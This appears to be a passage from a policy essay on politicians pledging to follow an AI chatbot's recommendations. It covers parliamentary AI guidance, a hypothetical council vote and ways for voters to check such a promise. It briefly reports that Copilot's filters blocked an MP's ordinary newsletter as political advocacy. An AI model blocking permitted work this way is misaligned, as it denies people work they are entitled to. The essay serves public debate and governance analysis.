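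The UK Parliament built an AI agent for one MP to sort emails, forward requests for personal help to a caseworker and draft replies to campaign letters. Its cost and complexity kept it from going live, according to Davies, and staff are rebuilding it with a cheaper tool. An agent like this could save an MP a lot of time, but a resident who gets a quick template reply has no more influence than before.

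The AI also has to be available to the office-holder. One parliament at the Rome meeting had lost its model two weeks earlier, when the provider switched it off, and had to find and test a replacement at short notice. A service can also block political work while it is running normally. Davies reports that Copilot stopped an MP from writing a newsletter because its filters block requests that look like political advocacy or attempts to influence an election.

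### Rules for members who use AI

Members who never promised to obey an AI also use it heavily. According to the IPU, preliminary data show that 88 per cent of parliaments now use AI in some form, and much of this use is informal and undeclared. Notizie.it's *Come l’intelligenza artificiale sta cambiando il lavoro parlamentare* reports that in an internal survey of 518 assistants at France's National Assembly in early 2026, about half said they used AI every day.

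Mike Reader, a British Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that many of his colleagues use ChatGPT daily for letters and speeches. He thinks the phrase "I rise to speak" is a sign of this. PoliticsHome counted 601 uses of the phrase in Parliament in the year of its analysis, up from 131 in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same months of 2023. The phrase is an old parliamentary cliché and an election interrupted the 2024 session, so the count can't show how many speeches a chatbot wrote, but the large rise over 2023 fits Reader's account.

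Several parliaments have responded with guidance:

- **Britain.** UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members* covers both Houses and members' staff. The current advice doesn't ban AI, according to w4mp's *Human First, AI Aware*, published on a website for people who work for MPs. It holds members and their staff responsible for AI-produced work and for decisions they make with AI's guidance.
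- **Italy.** A committee of the Chamber of Deputies began examining a 33-page draft on 30 July 2026 and planned to adopt it in September. Its four rules are to keep a human in charge, keep confidential material out of public AI tools, check sources, and disclose AI's role when it has significantly affected material for the public, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*.
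- **Poland.** The office that runs the lower house adopted binding rules in November 2025, but COSAC notes that they cover its employees' work.

Miller's plan would conflict with the Italian draft, under which AI supports human judgement and never replaces it. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* summarises the IPU's own guidelines, published in December 2024, as setting out the same principle, especially for deliberation and decision-making. Italy's Senate went further in its reply to COSAC, saying that parliamentary decisions cannot be delegated to machines. But a deputy could follow all of this guidance and still cast every vote as a chatbot recommended, provided the deputy read each answer, agreed with it and accepted responsibility.

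Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, finds a related gap in the IPU's latest survey of 118 parliamentary chambers. The survey report mostly makes staff responsible for AI and does not discuss whether elected members should answer for how their parliament uses it. According to the report itself, accountability "remains largely unaddressed".

### One committee meeting

A hypothetical seven-member council committee is deciding whether to give the town's refuse collection to a cheaper company for five years. Three members are in favour and three are against. The seventh, Nora, has promised to do what her chatbot recommends. She gave it the public papers the day before, and it estimated that the council would save $400,000 and recommended voting yes.

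Forty minutes into the meeting, a member proposes an amendment that would have the new company also collect glass every week. The chair will call a vote in ten minutes. Nora can photograph the amendment and probably get an answer from her chatbot within a minute or two. If the chatbot compares the new wording with the whole contract, she may know more about the amendment than colleagues who have only skimmed it.

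But the amendment doesn't include a cost, and the finance officer has just said that weekly glass collection would be expensive. Nora has to decide which of the officer's remarks to type in, and she can't listen closely to the rest of the debate while she types. She could ask for a short adjournment, as any member could. If the chair refuses and the chatbot doesn't respond in time, she has to abstain or decide for herself. With the others split three to three, abstaining would leave a tie, which on many councils the chair would then decide.

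**The confidential paper.** The amendment fails, and the clerk hands out legal advice. If the council signs the five-year contract, its present contractor will sue, with a 30 per cent chance of winning $2 million. The expected cost of the lawsuit is:

0.30 × $2 million = $600,000

The contract would therefore lose the council $200,000 on average instead of saving it $400,000.

Nora can't paste this advice into a public chatbot, and even asking about it in general terms could reveal its contents. An approved system may not solve the problem either. Davies reports that the UK Parliament paused the full rollout of Copilot while staff checked old document permissions, because the tool might have shown privileged material to people who shouldn't see it. If the council had a secure system cleared for legal advice, Nora could use that.

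Otherwise she knows that her chatbot said yes without taking the most important fact into account. If she obeys, she votes for a contract she expects will lose money. If she overrides the chatbot, she breaks her promise and can't fully explain why in public. Other members can't discuss the paper in public either, but they never promised to ignore it.

According to the legal advice, the present contractor won't sue over a one-year trial. Omar, who opposes the five-year contract, offers to vote for a trial if Nora will too. The trial would save $80,000, far better than an expected loss of $200,000. But the chatbot has no information about the lawsuit, so it would compare saving $400,000 with saving $80,000 and would probably tell Nora to reject the offer.

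Omar could have made a deal with Nora if the chatbot had ranked several outcomes before the meeting. It might have put the five-year contract first, then a three-year contract, then a one-year trial, and no change last. Once the five-year contract could no longer pass, Nora could then accept anything better than no change. Trade negotiators often work with a range like this. She should keep the ranking private until after the vote, because if Omar knew she could accept a one-year trial, he would have no reason to offer her three years.

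A deal that depends on a later vote would be harder to make, since Nora doesn't know what the chatbot will recommend next month. She could use her system prompt to instruct it to honour any commitments she had made. Colleagues could then bargain with her almost as they do with anyone else, but only because she would be deciding for herself which commitments to make.

### A promise that voters could check

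Courts are very unlikely to make Nora keep her promise, so voters would have to check for themselves whether she does. This would be much easier if she had put five things in writing before the election.

| Item | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named operator and provider | Whom to question and whose interests to look up | Whether somebody else influences the operator |
| Published system prompt and model version | The standing instructions, which anyone can test | Whether the operator really uses them, and what the provider adds |
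| Public log of questions and answers | What the operator asked and what the AI answered | Whether the operator left anything out |
| Written override rule | When the office-holder may refuse | How she will judge unclear cases |
| Plan for a withdrawn model | What happens if the provider switches the model off | Whether the replacement will give the same answers |

A published system prompt would have shown Cheyenne's voters that VIC was supposed to be sceptical of lofty proposals. They could also have pasted it into the same model and asked their own questions. But they would not have seen the provider's own instructions and filters, which can be important, as when a filter blocked the MP's newsletter.

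The public log would disclose much more than most politicians do. In November 2025 the House of Commons gave every parliamentary account holder access to Copilot Chat and kept no records of how they used it, according to Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025). A log wouldn't stop the operator from asking the AI privately first, though she could reduce suspicion by publishing each question in advance, along with how many times she will run it. The log would have to omit confidential questions until the council released the papers, but it should at least show that questions have been withheld.

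Voters would need to read the log carefully. Suppose Nora casts 200 votes in a year and follows the chatbot on 194 of them, or 97 per cent. If 170 of the votes were unanimous and she followed it on all of those, her six overrides were all among the 30 contested votes, where her choice was most likely to matter. She followed the chatbot on 80 per cent of those.

A useful override rule might let Nora reject an instruction if it is unlawful, depends on a fact she knows is false, or was given without considering a confidential paper that could change the result. She would then have to publish her reasons within a week, as far as the law allowed. This rule would have covered the refuse contract. If it also let her reject any instruction that seemed unwise, her promise to follow the AI would commit her to very little.

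In case the model is withdrawn, Nora could name a replacement in advance and run both models on the same hundred past council votes. If they agreed on 90, voters could expect a switch to change roughly one vote in ten on similar questions. She should also say what she would do until the replacement was ready, since the council would continue to meet.

Voters would also need to agree on what counts as failure. Davies noticed that people in the UK Parliament often described the same AI project in different ways once it was over. She drafted questions for them to settle at the start, including what problem they want to solve, whether they need AI for it and what their "Plan B" is. Candidates could answer the same questions before the election so that they couldn't redefine success afterwards.

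### Obeying an AI or consulting one

Nora could instead promise to consult the AI on every vote, publish its answer, and then decide for herself and give her own reasons. She would keep much of the benefit of an AI that reads long reports, because she would receive the same analysis either way.

The best argument for full obedience is that Nora might use her freedom badly. Suppose the AI gives the right answer on 80 of 100 yes-or-no votes, judged by what voters would want if they knew all the facts. Nora overrides it ten times. If six of those ten instructions were wrong, she corrects six mistakes and makes four new ones, so 82 votes come out right. If only three were wrong, she corrects three mistakes and makes seven new ones, and the total falls to 76. Overriding helps only if more than half of the instructions she rejects are wrong.

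That becomes harder as models improve, because they make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are likely to be less obvious. Obedience would also protect voters from some lobbying. A developer who wins Nora over at dinner gains nothing if she can't change her vote, though he may then lobby the operator instead.

The best argument for open consultation is that Nora would have reasons for her overrides. She sees confidential papers and hears what people say in the room, so she will sometimes know that an instruction is wrong, as she did with the refuse contract. She can also change her mind when a colleague makes a good argument, and explain to residents why she voted against what they wanted.

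The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity goes further in UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview about his book on AI. He says that people can cope with incomplete information by filling in the gaps, whereas machines need everything spelled out. Current language models fill in gaps all the time, and sometimes do it well, so his claim is too strong for them. But Nora's chatbot had no reason to suspect that a confidential paper existed, so it couldn't allow for one.

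Innerarity also criticises what he calls a "democracy of recommendations", in which software infers what people want from their digital footprints. He thinks this rests on a mistaken idea of what preferences are. His criticism applies more to systems that predict residents' opinions than to VIC, which was supposed to work from documents and arguments.

Open consultation can turn into obedience without anyone noticing. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people usually followed a chatbot's wrong advice even though they hadn't promised to. Nora might do the same, then ask the chatbot to write the reasons she presents as her own. Writing down her vote and reasons before consulting the chatbot would guard against this.

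If Nora published these notes with the AI's answer, voters could review the votes where the two had differed after a year and judge which had been right more often. Full obedience wouldn't produce this record, because nobody would know what Nora had thought. A voter who distrusts every politician on the ballot might still reasonably prefer obedience if they had good grounds to trust the operator. For most voters, consultation with a public log seems better, since it gives them the AI's analysis and a councillor who can act on information the AI lacks.
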